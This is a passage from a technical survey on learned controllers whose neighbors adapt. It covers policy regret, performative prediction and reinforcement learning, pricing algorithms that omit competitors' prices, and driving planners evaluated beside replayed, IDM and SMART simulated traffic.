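A controller could instead learn from the real neighbor. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this well against every neighbor. Their counterexample is a neighbor that never forgets the first round. If the learner starts with one particular action, it suffers the maximum loss in every later round, whatever it does. A learner that starts with this action with probability p loses about pT on average over T rounds, and it cannot find out which action to avoid without taking it. Its external regret is zero, because after the first round all actions are equally bad.

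If the neighbor's reaction depends only on the last m rounds, the learner can repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and learn from the block's average payoff, which mostly reflects the neighbor's reaction to that action. In the pricing example, undercutting earns 1 more than holding in any single round, but holding earns 0.8 more per round over a block of ten. Holding averages 2.0 and undercutting 1.2 if the previous block was all holding, and they average 1.8 and 1.0 if it was all undercutting. An ordinary learning algorithm that receives these averages will learn to hold.

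Learning in blocks is slower. With a finite set of actions, the method of Arora and colleagues keeps policy regret over T rounds on the order of T^(2/3), while ordinary algorithms keep external regret on the order of √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,000.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that in Markov games no algorithm can learn from a reasonable amount of data if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes how it responds over time. Even if the opponent has a short memory and a fixed way of responding, learning is too hard when the learner has exponentially many strategies to choose from. The paper restores the √T rate by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar strategies. Arora reaches the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, when neither side sees the full state,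 and extends the result to opponents whose memory fades geometrically.

Some neighbors that keep learning meet these conditions, and others don't. A neighbor that retrains every week on last week's data has a bounded memory, and one that gives old data steadily less weight has a fading memory. One that averages everything it has seen has neither kind of memory. A neighbor that always computes its exact best response may violate the similarity condition, because a tiny change in the learner's policy can change which action is best. So the positive results apply to neighbors that adapt smoothly and by a fixed rule.

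### Two learners that keep re-solving

Now suppose the neighbor is a learner of the same kind. In the tank with free pumping, each pump's best response is the gain that brings the sum of the two gains to 1. If both pumps trained alone, they start with k1 = k2 = 1. Every night, each pump recomputes its best response to the gain the other used that day. On the first night, both set their gain to 0, because the other pump already removes the whole surplus. The next day neither pump corrects the level, so that night both return to a gain of 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

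Taking turns ends the cycle at once. If only pump 1 re-solves on the first night, its gain moves to 0 while pump 2's stays at 1. The gains now add up to 1, and re-solving again would change neither one.

Every calculation in the cycle is correct for the data it used, but by the time one pump applies the result, the other pump has changed too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this kind of learning violates the assumption of a fixed environment, which single-agent convergence proofs require.

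Learning algorithms usually move only part of the way toward the best response at each update. Let N pumps share the tank, let each move a fraction α of the way (the step size), and let E be the amount by which the sum of all the gains exceeds 1. Each pump's best response is then exactly E below its current gain. Every pump lowers its gain by αE, the sum falls by NαE, and the new error is

E′ = (1 − Nα) · E.

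The error shrinks as long as Nα is below 2, and it vanishes in one round if Nα = 1. At Nα = 2, as with two pumps that re-solve fully, the error changes sign each round but stays the same size. Above 2 it grows. With three pumps that re-solve fully, it doubles in size and changes sign each round. If their gains initially add up to 1.1, the successive errors are 0.1, −0.2, 0.4, −0.8 and 1.6, and the loop is unstable once the error exceeds 1 in size.

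Whether learning is stable depends on how many other controllers are learning. With a step size of 0.1, ten pumps settle in one round, but with thirty pumps the error doubles every round. A developer who tunes the step size in a simulator with only a few learners would not see this instability.

Penalizing effort also helps the gains settle, because each pump then responds less than one-for-one to a change in the other's gain. With the penalty weight w = 1, a pump trained alone learns a gain of 0.62 instead of 1. If two such pumps then repeatedly re-solve at the same time, their gains go from 0.62 to 0.20, 0.46, 0.29 and 0.40, and approach 0.36. However, the average of x² ends up about 9% above its minimum.

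### The Lucas critique

Economists face a similar problem when they forecast the effects of government policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, that an equation fitted to past data may forecast well while policy stays the same but poorly when it changes. Households and firms based their past behavior partly on the old policy, and they will behave differently under a new one.

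The usual example is inflation. A government notices that unemployment was low in years of high inflation, so it accepts more inflation, hoping to create jobs. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the old relationship no longer holds. Similarly, a log of traffic around a cautious car is weak evidence of how other drivers would behave around an assertive one, because they would adapt to it.

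Many economists responded by modeling what people want and expect, and deriving their behavior from that. A simulator could in principle model neighbors the same way, giving them goals and a learning rule instead of recorded movements. But a designer who cannot obtain a competitor's controller is unlikely to know the controller's goals.

### Retraining until nothing changes

A developer can also deploy the policy, record how the neighbors respond, retrain on the new data and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies when this procedure converges. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. If a bank expects a borrower to default, for example, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

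"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two goals. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged after people have responded to it. For a learned controller, a stable policy is a best response to the neighbor's behavior after the neighbor has adapted to that policy. An optimal policy gets the highest reward of any policy once the neighbor has adapted to it.

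In their coin example, a feature x is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is 0.5 + θx. The prediction influences the coin, so with one choice of numbers the true chance is 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)x. Retraining from θ = 0 gives θ = 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches the stable value 0.25, where the predictions are exactly right. The average squared error is lowest at about θ = 0.33, where it is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable value. The model with θ = 0.33 exaggerates the effect of x, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error overall.

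Retraining converges to a single stable model if a small change in the model shifts the data only a little and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Smooth means that the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most q, and strongly convex means that the loss curves upward at a rate of at least c in every direction. If each unit of change in the model shifts the data by at most s, one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most s·q/c, so the process converges if s·q/c is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples showing that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions does not hold.

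Sometimes no stable model exists. In another example from the same paper, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 if it predicts less. The same thing would happen to a navigation app if every driver avoided a road whenever the app predicted at least medium congestion. With each retraining, the app would switch between predicting an empty road and a full one, much as the two pumps alternate between gains of 0 and 1.

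### Retraining a controller

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to controllers whose deployment changes both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Their convergence proof requires the environment to respond smoothly. It also requires regularization, a penalty that the learner subtracts from its reward. The penalty is (λ/2) times the sum of the squares of the policy's discounted visits to each combination of state and action, so it favors policies that spread their visits widely. The proof holds if

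λ > 12 · S^1.5 · (2e_r + 5S·e_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, γ the discount factor, and e_r and e_p limit how strongly the rewards and the transition probabilities respond to the policy. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to be above about 2 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty of that size would swamp them.

In the experiments of Mandal and colleagues, retraining could settle with a much smaller λ. A learner steered a shared actor across a grid, and follower agents could override its choice of direction for a small penalty. After each retraining, the followers computed a new response to the learner's latest policy. A sharpness parameter set how abruptly they switched to the action that looked best. With λ = 1, retraining settled when the followers responded gradually but not when the sharpness was 200. At a sharpness of 10, it settled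 only if λ was large enough. When the learner took gradient steps instead of fully re-solving, retraining converged with small steps and diverged with large ones, as in the tank. The experiment tests a neighbor that adapts, but these followers adapt immediately and by a fixed rule.

Even when retraining settles, the stable solution it reaches can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In the tank with w = 1, the stable gains are 0.36 each, and each pump's average cost (x² plus squared effort) is 1.23 times the noise variance. If pump 1 instead fixes its gain at 0.1 and lets pump 2 adapt, pump 2 raises its gain to 0.54. Pump 1's cost then falls to 1.16, about the lowest it can reach, while pump 2's rises to 1.48.

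Retraining would not find this policy or keep it. If pump 1 retrained beside a neighbor with a gain of 0.54, it would raise its own gain to 0.24 and start moving back toward 0.36. The policy is optimal for the controller that commits first, but it is not an improvement for the tank's owner, because the combined cost of the two pumps is about 8% higher.

The gap between stable and optimal policies is small if neighbors respond only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most 2Ls/c, where L measures how steeply the loss changes with the data. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) seeks the optimal policy directly. It notes that earlier work on performative reinforcement learning used repeated retraining and reached stable policies that were suboptimal.

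Newer theory also covers neighbors that respond abruptly. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the smoothness conditions are hard to verify and can fail when other agents play best responses. His learner deploys a mixture of policies and draws one at random for each episode. He proves, without assuming anything about how the environment responds, that such mixtures can always approach local stability, which holds exactly when no small change would help. Global stability means that no alternative policy would do better, on average, in the environments that the mixture produces. Mandal constructs a case in which one mixture is perfectly stable locally, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. A development team that retrains until small changes stop helping may therefore still have missed a much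 better policy.

### Sellers that leave out their competitors

Sellers that learn demand from their own sales can make the static-neighbor assumption even without a simulator. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) studies two competing sellers that each estimate demand as a function of their own price alone. Some researchers had conjectured that such models still capture the effects of competition because the data come from a competitive market.

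With numbers from Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, seller 1's demand is

d₁ = 2.5 − p₁ + 0.4·p₂ + noise,

and seller 2's demand has the same form. Costs are zero. At the Nash equilibrium both charge 1.56. If they maximized their joint revenue, both would charge 2.08. But seller 1 fits the line d₁ = A + B·p₁ to its past prices and sales, and then charges the price that maximizes revenue on that line.

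The result depends on how the two prices moved together in the data. Let ρ be the average rise in p₂ when p₁ rises by 1. The fitted slope B is then −1 + 0.4ρ, because the regression attributes the effect of the competitor's price to the seller's own. If both sellers do this and ρ stays constant, their common price settles at 2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4ρ):

| ρ | Fitted slope | Price | Revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
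| −1 | −1.4 | 1.25 | 2.19 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.08 | 2.60 |

If the prices varied independently, the omission does no harm and the sellers reach the Nash equilibrium. If the prices rose and fell together, customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, and both sellers end up charging the cartel price. If the prices moved in opposite directions, the effect is reversed.

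Cooper and colleagues found that prices could converge to the Nash equilibrium, to the cooperative solution, or to one of many other limits that depended on the initial conditions. The outcome depended on what the sellers knew and how they estimated demand. Some limits gave the sellers more revenue than the Nash equilibrium. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, note that Cooper and colleagues established the many limits by constructing, for each target price, a short history after which prices stay at that level. This shows which prices can persist, but not which ones ordinary data would lead to.

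Baek and colleagues therefore start from a natural scenario in which firms first post independent random prices, then stop experimenting and keep refitting their demand lines. If the firms' average prices in the first phase are similar and on the same side of the Nash price, their later prices move in the same direction as both learn. This shared movement creates the correlation that the first phase lacked, and final prices end up above Nash. In the example, prices eventually reach 2.08 if both firms start with small experiments around 1.3, and stay around 1.8 if they start there. In simulations calibrated to apartment rentals in Greater Boston, prices also ended above the competitive level across a broad range of starting conditions.

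Wu and Zeevi reach a different conclusion because their sellers never stop experimenting. Prices converge to the Nash equilibrium as long as independent price experiments continue at full strength. When the experiments fade over time, the outcome depends on chance. In three simulated markets with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. Full-strength experiments also reduce revenue, so sellers that all ignore one another earn less than at the Nash equilibrium.

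Whether omitting the competitor's price raises a seller's revenue also depends on what the other seller does. Wu and Zeevi find that in a mixed market, where one seller includes its competitor's price and the other omits it, the first earns the Nash revenue in the long run and the second earns less. Including the competitor's price is the better choice whatever the other seller does. Even at the collusive price, a seller that knew the true demand could cut its price from 2.08 to 1.67 and raise its revenue from 2.60 to 2.78 until the other seller reacted.

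Whether sellers gain from higher prices also depends on the kind of product. *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020) models sellers that misjudge how demand responds to price, and finds equilibrium prices above the Nash level for both substitutes and complements. Sellers of substitutes, such as two brands of coffee, gain from the higher prices, but sellers of complements, such as coffee machines and the capsules that fit them, lose because each seller's high price also reduces demand for the other's product.

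*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes algorithms that raise prices through statistical mistakes from those that learn collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat, the rule the copying shop followed. Customers pay more in either case, and a seller whose revenue rises has little reason to look for the mistake.

### Why independent learners often succeed

Despite these cycles and biases, controllers that learn independently, each treating the others as part of its environment, often do well, and theory explains some of their success. Mandal cites proofs that independent policy-gradient learners converge in two-player zero-sum games and in Markov potential games. In a potential game, a single function tracks how much any player gains by changing its own policy, so players that each improve their own results also increase that function.

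The tank with free pumping is a potential game, because both pumps minimize the same average of x². They still cycle if both re-solve fully at the same time, but they settle if they take smaller steps. The step size therefore has to be limited even when controllers share an objective. The same problem occurs in more complex systems, such as Qiu and colleagues' cloud controllers, which kept adapting to one another without settling.

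Independent learning also has experimental support. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), de Witt and colleagues reported that independent learners performed as well as or better than leading methods that pool information across agents during training. The learners fought battles in a computer game as one team with a shared reward. They were tested with the same teammates they had trained with, so the result does not show how any of them would perform beside another developer's controller.

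## Driving simulators: the same policy tested against different neighbors

The StarCraft learners never played with unfamiliar teammates, but a driving simulator makes it easy to test directly what happens when a policy's neighbors are replaced. A researcher can take a finished driving policy, stop all learning, and run it through the same scenes several times with different software moving the other cars. The policy, the roads and the starting positions stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the new neighbors.

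A lower score in the new traffic can still be hard to interpret. The policy may have relied on some pattern in the old traffic's behavior, or the new traffic may be harder for any policy to drive in. The experiments below differ a good deal in how well they separate these two explanations.

### A planner that waited for the car behind

*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021), an early example from Lyft's self-driving division, simulates traffic with a neural network. For each simulated vehicle, the network takes an overhead image of the surrounding road and outputs a steering angle and a speed. It learned from 1,000 hours of recorded driving. To test whether the simulated cars reacted, the team placed a stationary car in front of a moving one. The SimNet car avoided a collision in 97% of scenes, whereas a car replaying its recorded path never did.

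They then used SimNet to examine a planner that had learned by behavioral cloning, which means that it had trained to copy what a human driver did in each recorded situation. They ran the planner in replayed traffic and in SimNet traffic and counted its errors:

| Error | Replayed traffic | SimNet traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Collision from behind | 60 | 2 |
| Collision from the side | 4 | 9 |
| Collision in front | 2 | 2 |
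| Passiveness (failing to move when it should) | 32 | 124 |

Some of the 60 rear collisions were artifacts of replay, in which the planner drove a little more slowly than the human. In others, the planner made a real mistake by failing to start at a green light, and the replayed car behind ran into it. In SimNet traffic the car behind stops, so the same mistake counts as passiveness.

This relabeling can't account for the whole increase, because passiveness rose by 92 cases and there were only 60 rear collisions to relabel. In individual scenes, Bergamini and colleagues found that the planner would not start at an intersection while the cars around it were standing still. In one scene it was waiting for the car behind to move slightly.

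The recordings suggest how the planner could have acquired this habit. When a light turns green, a group of cars starts within a few seconds, so nearby movement is a good predictor that the human driver is about to go. Behavioral cloning rewards any feature that predicts the driver's action, whether or not the driver was responding to it. This error is usually called causal confusion.

Replay hides the error because the car behind always begins to roll at its recorded time. The planner takes that movement as its cue and drives off as if it were responding to the green light. In reactive traffic, the planner and the car behind each wait for the other to move. The planner was not trained in a simulator, so the static-neighbor assumption came from the recordings.

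The count of 124 is probably higher than it would be on a road. SimNet also learned by imitation, and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that its cars have the same fault. A human driver in the next lane would start at the green light, which might prompt the planner to start too, but a SimNet car might stay stopped. The team found the fault by inspecting scenes, so its existence is better established than its frequency.

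### Thirteen planners in three kinds of traffic

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *When Planners Meet Reality*. They added a learned traffic model called SMART to nuPlan, a benchmark whose traffic otherwise replays a log or follows the IDM car-following formula. SMART divides driving into short standard movements. Every half second, it uses the recent scene and the current positions of all the cars, including the one under test, to pick the most probable next movement for each traffic car, much as a language model predicts the next word. A SMART car can therefore respond to a vehicle in the next lane, which an IDM car cannot do.

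Hagedorn and colleagues used the trained networks that each planner's developers had released, so no planner had a chance to adjust to the new traffic. Their 14 planners include the recorded human drive, played back unchanged. The main test, Val14, has 1,090 scenes of 15 seconds each. Each scene's score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort and the time margin before a possible collision. The score drops to zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

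The table gives the mean score for each type of planner, calculated from the published results:

| Type of planner | Replay | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules (2 planners) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 83.0 |
| Rules combined with learned parts (4) | 82.8 | 81.5 | 78.3 |
| Imitation learning only (6) | 68.3 | 65.3 | 60.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (CaRL) | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| Recorded human drive | 94 | 80 | 76 |

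Hagedorn and colleagues ran the IDM and SMART conditions themselves but took the replay scores from earlier publications, so the comparison between IDM and SMART traffic is better controlled.

Planners that learned only by imitation lost the most on average at both steps, but individual planners varied widely. Between replay and IDM traffic, PlanTF lost 8 points and Diffusion Planner lost 7, while PDM-Open gained 5. PDM-Open receives only its own motion and the center line of its route as inputs. It cannot see other cars, so it could not have learned a cue like the one in the SimNet experiment. This may partly explain why its scores were fairly stable (50, 55 and 53), although a planner that ignores traffic is not a good model for other planners.

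The recorded human drive, a useful control, lost 14 points when IDM cars replaced the recorded ones. That was more than any planner lost, though the people who drove those routes had not overfitted to a simulator. Their path suited the cars around them at the time, and the playback cannot adjust when other cars take different positions. So a planner that loses points between replay and reactive traffic has not necessarily learned anything false about its neighbors.

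The control is limited because a playback, unlike a planner, cannot respond to the new traffic. Its 14-point loss measures how much the scenes changed, not how much a competent driver would lose. Comparing planners with one another across the same swap is more informative.

The human drive scored 76 beside SMART cars and 80 beside IDM cars, even though SMART reproduces recorded traffic much more closely. Over eight seconds, SMART cars were on average 0.75 meters from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 meters for IDM cars. Hagedorn and colleagues found that IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early, which makes the traffic easier to drive in. If that explains the difference, part of every planner's drop in score under SMART comes from harder traffic and would have occurred whatever traffic it had trained in.

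On a second test of 280 difficult scenes, the rule-based planners lost more than the pure imitation planners when traffic changed from IDM to SMART, reversing the earlier pattern. The average losses were 4.5 and 2.8 points. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that fixed rules handle negotiation poorly, for example in tight merges. This may be right, but there were only two rule-based planners, and they lost 7 and 2 points, so the average depends heavily on one of them.

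The paper also argues that IDM traffic distorts the ranking of planners. In the main test the distortion was small. Only one pair of the 13 planners strictly swapped order when SMART replaced the IDM, although some ties formed or broke. A developer choosing the best planner for ordinary scenes would have made nearly the same choice with either kind of traffic, but testing with IDM traffic would have led them to somewhat overestimate how well that planner drove beside SMART cars.

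### Dense lane changes

The largest changes occurred in 30 lane-change scenes from a benchmark called interPlan, which adds extra vehicles to real scenes. There are ten scenes each with low, medium and high density. These are some of the scores at high density:

| Planner | How it was made | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 66 | 29 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 74 | 42 |
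| PlanCNN | Imitation | 61 | 0 |
| DTPP | Imitation and rules | 73 | 24 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 62 | 46 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 63 | 53 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 16 | 27 |

CaRL is the most interesting case because it trained in nuPlan beside IDM cars, which pushed it toward a best response to drivers who leave large gaps. When SMART replaced the IDM, CaRL lost only 3 points in the ordinary scenes. Its score rose from 63 to 69 in the low-density interPlan scenes and from 38 to 49 in the medium-density ones, but fell by more than half in dense traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues take this as a sign that CaRL is sensitive to the traffic it trained in.

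The numbers are compatible with that reading, but they don't establish it. Ten scenes is a small sample, although an average loss of 37 points means that at least four of the ten went worse. A more serious problem is that planners trained to copy human drivers, without IDM cars around them, also lost many points. PlanCNN fell from 61 to 0. Hagedorn and colleagues say that at this density SMART cars often leave no feasible gap for a lane change, which makes the task nearly impossible. A planner that keeps trying to change lanes will then do badly however it was trained. In one of their examples, CaRL suddenly changes lanes inside an intersection and is hit by a SMART car that had not predicted the move. The rule-based planners lost fewer points partly because they tended to stay in their lane.

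Training a second copy of CaRL beside SMART cars and running both copies through the same dense scenes could settle the matter. If the second copy recovered most of the 37 points, the original's training beside IDM cars would explain the loss. If it also scored about 29, the scenes would simply be hard. Hagedorn and colleagues propose training CaRL this way as a next step.

Replacing the traffic can also raise a planner's score for reasons largely unrelated to its skill. When nuPlan's IDM planner drives among IDM cars, neither it nor the other cars detect vehicles in the next lane, so a car changing lanes seems to appear suddenly, which leads to collisions and hard braking. With SMART cars, which detect vehicles across lanes, the same planner's score rose by up to 12% in some types of scene.

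### A policy that trained only on replay

If training on replay made policies dependent on replayed behavior, one would expect DriveMLP, which learned entirely among replayed cars, to do badly in reactive traffic. But Canevaro and colleagues report that it lost less than planners that learned by imitation. These are the scores on Val14:

| Planner | Replay | IDM traffic | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
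| DriveMLP | 90.4 | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Flow Planner | 90.4 | 83.3 | 7.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 82.8 | 7.1 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 77.0 | 7.3 |
| PLUTO, without its rule-based refinement | 88.9 | 78.1 | 10.8 |

DriveMLP and Flow Planner start from the same score, which makes the comparison unusually clear. On another set of scenes, Test14, DriveMLP even improved slightly in IDM traffic, from 86.4 to 87.1, while Flow Planner fell from 89.9 to 82.9. (Hagedorn and colleagues tested PLUTO with its refinement step, in which hand-written rules adjust the plan, and it went from 93 to 87. Rules seem to have reduced its loss as well.)

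DriveMLP differs from the other planners in size, form of output and other ways, so Canevaro and colleagues also trained one network design by several methods. After behavioral cloning, the network scored 53.6 in replay and 32.4 in IDM traffic, a loss of 21 points. After reinforcement learning with DriveMLP's reward for staying close to the recorded driver, it lost only 3.9 points. Two other methods also let the policy drive during training and experience the results of its own actions. The resulting policies scored higher in IDM traffic than in replay, slightly in one case and clearly in the other, but both were weaker overall. A small transformer showed a similar contrast, losing 29 points after cloning and about 2 after reinforcement learning.

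The training method strongly affected how well a policy handled new neighbors, even though none of these policies had encountered a reactive car before the test. In theory, a policy trained on replay should be at a disadvantage when neighbors react, but in these scenes that disadvantage was smaller than that of never having driven during training.

Canevaro and colleagues suggest this is because a planner that learns by imitation may pick up correlations between other cars' positions and the correct action that hold only as long as those cars follow the log. The SimNet planner had this fault. They hypothesize that reinforcement learning teaches the policy to depend less on such correlations and more on its own motion.

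In support, they cite an experiment in which they withheld the car's own speed, acceleration, steering angle and turning rate from the network. Adding these inputs raised the score after reinforcement learning from 78.8 to 90.4 but slightly lowered the score after cloning, from 54.9 to 53.6. They ran this experiment only in replay, however. It shows that the policy makes good use of information about its own motion, but not whether this is why its score falls less when the traffic changes. To test that, they would have needed to score both versions in IDM traffic too, or to perturb the policy's observations of its neighbors.

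General skill at recovering from mistakes could also explain much of the advantage, regardless of what the policy has learned about other cars. During reinforcement learning, a policy makes mistakes and has to recover from them, so it gets practice in situations that the recorded driver never encountered. IDM traffic also produces unfamiliar situations. In a separate test, Canevaro and colleagues added random errors to the steering and acceleration commands. In IDM traffic, DriveMLP still scored above 82 with substantial errors, while Diffusion Planner dropped to nearly 40. Both explanations may be partly true.

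DriveMLP's advantage looks smaller when the score is broken into its components. When IDM cars replaced the recorded ones, DriveMLP's score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell by 2.8 points and Diffusion Planner's fell by 3.1. The two differed mainly in progress relative to the human driver, where Diffusion Planner lost 9.3 points and DriveMLP lost 3.3. DriveMLP's better result beside reactive cars therefore seems to come mostly from keeping up its progress, with little gain in safety. DriveMLP's score fell most in situations where other cars matter most, from 88.6 to 74.1 when starting a left turn and from 95.0 to 83.7 near several vehicles.

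Some planners do better than DriveMLP in reactive traffic, but Canevaro and colleagues compare it only with planners that learn mainly from human demonstrations. In tests by Hagedorn and colleagues, CaRL and the rule-based PDM-Closed both scored 93 in IDM traffic, though CaRL had the advantage of training beside IDM cars. On interPlan's 80 official scenes, DriveMLP's lead over Flow Planner nearly disappeared, with scores of 37.1 and 36.6. Canevaro and colleagues did not test DriveMLP beside SMART cars, so the only evidence that it tolerates new neighbors comes from replacing recorded cars with IDM cars.

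Their paper also confirms the result for the human control, with the recorded drive scoring 82.0 in IDM traffic, close to the 80 that Hagedorn and colleagues obtained. DriveMLP, which learned to imitate that drive, scored higher, presumably because the policy can brake for a car that isn't where it was in the log.

### Training beside replayed, reactive and mixed traffic

The experiments so far change the neighbors during testing. Other experiments change them during training and keep the test the same, so their results are more directly relevant to what a designer should do.

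*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* trained three versions of one driving model, among replayed cars, among reactive cars and among an equal mixture. Over full six-second runs, the differences were small. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision, depending on how often the model replaced its plan with a new one:

| Training | New plan every second | New plan every half second |
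|---|---|---|
| Recorded situations only, without driving | 2.74 | 3.95 |
| Driving among replayed cars | 2.24 | 3.08 |
| Driving among reactive cars | 2.10 | 3.35 |
| Driving among a mixture | 2.00 | 3.10 |

At one plan per second, scores from repeated runs typically varied by about 0.15 points around each average, which is at least as large as the 0.14-point gap between replayed and reactive training. The gap between the models that had driven during training and the one that had not is several times as large, which agrees with the DriveMLP results.

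All of these tests used replayed cars as neighbors. The paper argues that with reactive cars, the results would have depended on the quality of the traffic model as well as the driving model. That is a reasonable concern, but the choice meant that only the replay-trained model was tested among the kind of neighbor it had trained with. The experiment cannot show how either model would do beside neighbors that react.

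It is also unclear how reactive the reactive cars were. The traffic model gave each simulated car a destination taken from the recording. *Rectify, Don't Regret*, whose simulated traffic turned out to be effectively non-reactive, shares a lead author, Harsh Yadav, and a code repository with the goal-oriented study. If the same thing happened in the goal-oriented study, its three versions trained in more similar traffic than their labels suggest, which might help explain the small differences. However, the advantage of reactive training during the first second of a run would be surprising if the cars had not reacted at all.

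Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSCALE*, used a test that includes reactive traffic. Their planners work from camera images, so changing the traffic also means generating new pictures. Starting from a recorded scene, they moved the car off its original path, let the other cars either replay the log or follow the IDM, and rendered what the cameras would have seen. They then trained a planner on real scenes together with these simulated ones. The last two columns give its score on navhard, a set of difficult scenes, for two sizes of network:

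| Simulated training scenes | Number of scenes | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Replayed neighbors | 141,000 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| IDM neighbors | 120,000 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| IDM neighbors | 167,000 | 45.0 | 47.9 |

The planner scored higher with IDM neighbors than with replayed ones, by 0.7 points with the smaller network and 1.1 with the larger, even though it had 21,000 fewer simulated scenes. Tian and colleagues conclude that reactive neighbors make simulated data more effective. Both networks did better with IDM neighbors, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the comparison doesn't measure variation between training runs. Most of the improvement came from adding simulated scenes of any kind. With the smaller network, the planner gained 6.1 points from 120,000 IDM scenes and 5.4 from scenes with replayed neighbors.

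The two studies tested their policies under opposite conditions, and each found a slight advantage for reactive training in at least some settings. A more complete experiment would train one policy beside replayed cars and another beside reactive cars, then test both in both kinds of traffic, but neither study reports all four results. If each policy did best in the kind of traffic it trained in, the cause of the advantage would be a mismatch between training and test. If the policy trained in reactive traffic did better everywhere, reactive neighbors would be better for training in general.

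Replay appears to be a workable training environment as long as the policy drives in it, and reactive neighbors may add a small benefit. These studies have not tested a policy trained with one reactive model and tested with another, the situation in which CaRL lost more than half its score.

### How reactive the learned traffic is

The case for testing planners beside SMART cars depends on whether those cars respond as real drivers would. As evidence that they do, Hagedorn and colleagues cite results from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest for traffic models. SMART scores 0.76 for overall realism, compared with 0.62 for the IDM, and 0.80 for interaction between vehicles, compared with 0.72 for the IDM.

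*ReactSim-Bench* gives a reason to be careful with such scores. In the Waymo contest, the traffic model controls every vehicle, including the one that stands for the self-driving car, so it can coordinate them to avoid conflicts that would arise if a separate system drove one of them. The score measures how closely the resulting traffic matches recorded driving. A model can score well even if it can't cope with a car that behaves unexpectedly, as a planner under test sometimes will.

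ReactSim-Bench tests how a traffic model responds to a self-driving car it does not control. The benchmark uses Diffusion Planner to generate alternative paths for the car in nuPlan scenes, and keeps those that are physically possible, differ clearly from the recording and force other vehicles to respond. After a manual check of the paths, it contains 2,636 scenes. In 937 the car takes roughly its recorded route at a different speed, in 900 it is displaced sideways, for example by a lane change, and in 799 it goes in another direction. The traffic model's score depends on whether the simulated vehicles cause collisions, leave the road, drive against traffic or make impossible movements.

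Replayed traffic fails this test badly. The self-driving car collided with a replayed vehicle in 83% of the scenes, and in 98% some replayed vehicle came within half a second of a collision. The developers chose scenes that require a reaction, so these high rates are expected and are not an estimate of how often replay goes wrong in ordinary testing.

The test itself has a static neighbor, because the self-driving car follows a path fixed in advance and never responds to the simulated vehicles. The test can therefore show whether traffic gets out of the way, but not whether two drivers can settle who goes first. The measures also concern safety and legality, so timid traffic that stopped for everything might score well. Such traffic can also raise a planner's scores, as IDM cars did in nuPlan by yielding early.

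Even if SMART cars react realistically, they represent a narrow range of neighbors. SMART and many of the planners that Hagedorn and colleagues tested were trained on nuPlan recordings, so they imitate drivers from the same four cities. In their setup, SMART also always selects the most probable movement, so the simulated drivers respond the same way every time a scene repeats and never do anything rare but sensible. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest adding random variation as future work.

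In nearly all of this research, the neighbors represent human drivers. IDM cars and SMART cars run different programs, but both approximate the same people. Swapping one for the other in the simulator resembles moving a policy from the simulator to real traffic. It is a less direct guide to what happens when another company's automated cars replace human drivers, because those cars may share behaviors that no person has.

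The experiments in nuPlan also leave the other two changes untested. Neither Hagedorn et al. nor Canevaro et al. varied IDM settings such as headway, which would have been an easy way to study retuning. No simulated driver learns during a test, and a scene lasts only 15 seconds, so the experiments can't show what happens when a commuter learns over several weeks that one make of car always yields.

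The scores are hard to translate into outcomes on a road. A loss of 3 points might reflect a few more collisions or less progress overall, and these matter very differently to a passenger. Canevaro and colleagues also point out that planners of this type, which work from a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, have not yet fully moved from simulation to real cars. Until they do, there is little evidence on whether a planner that handles SMART cars well will handle human drivers equally well.

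## Shared infrastructure: controllers trained alone and then run together

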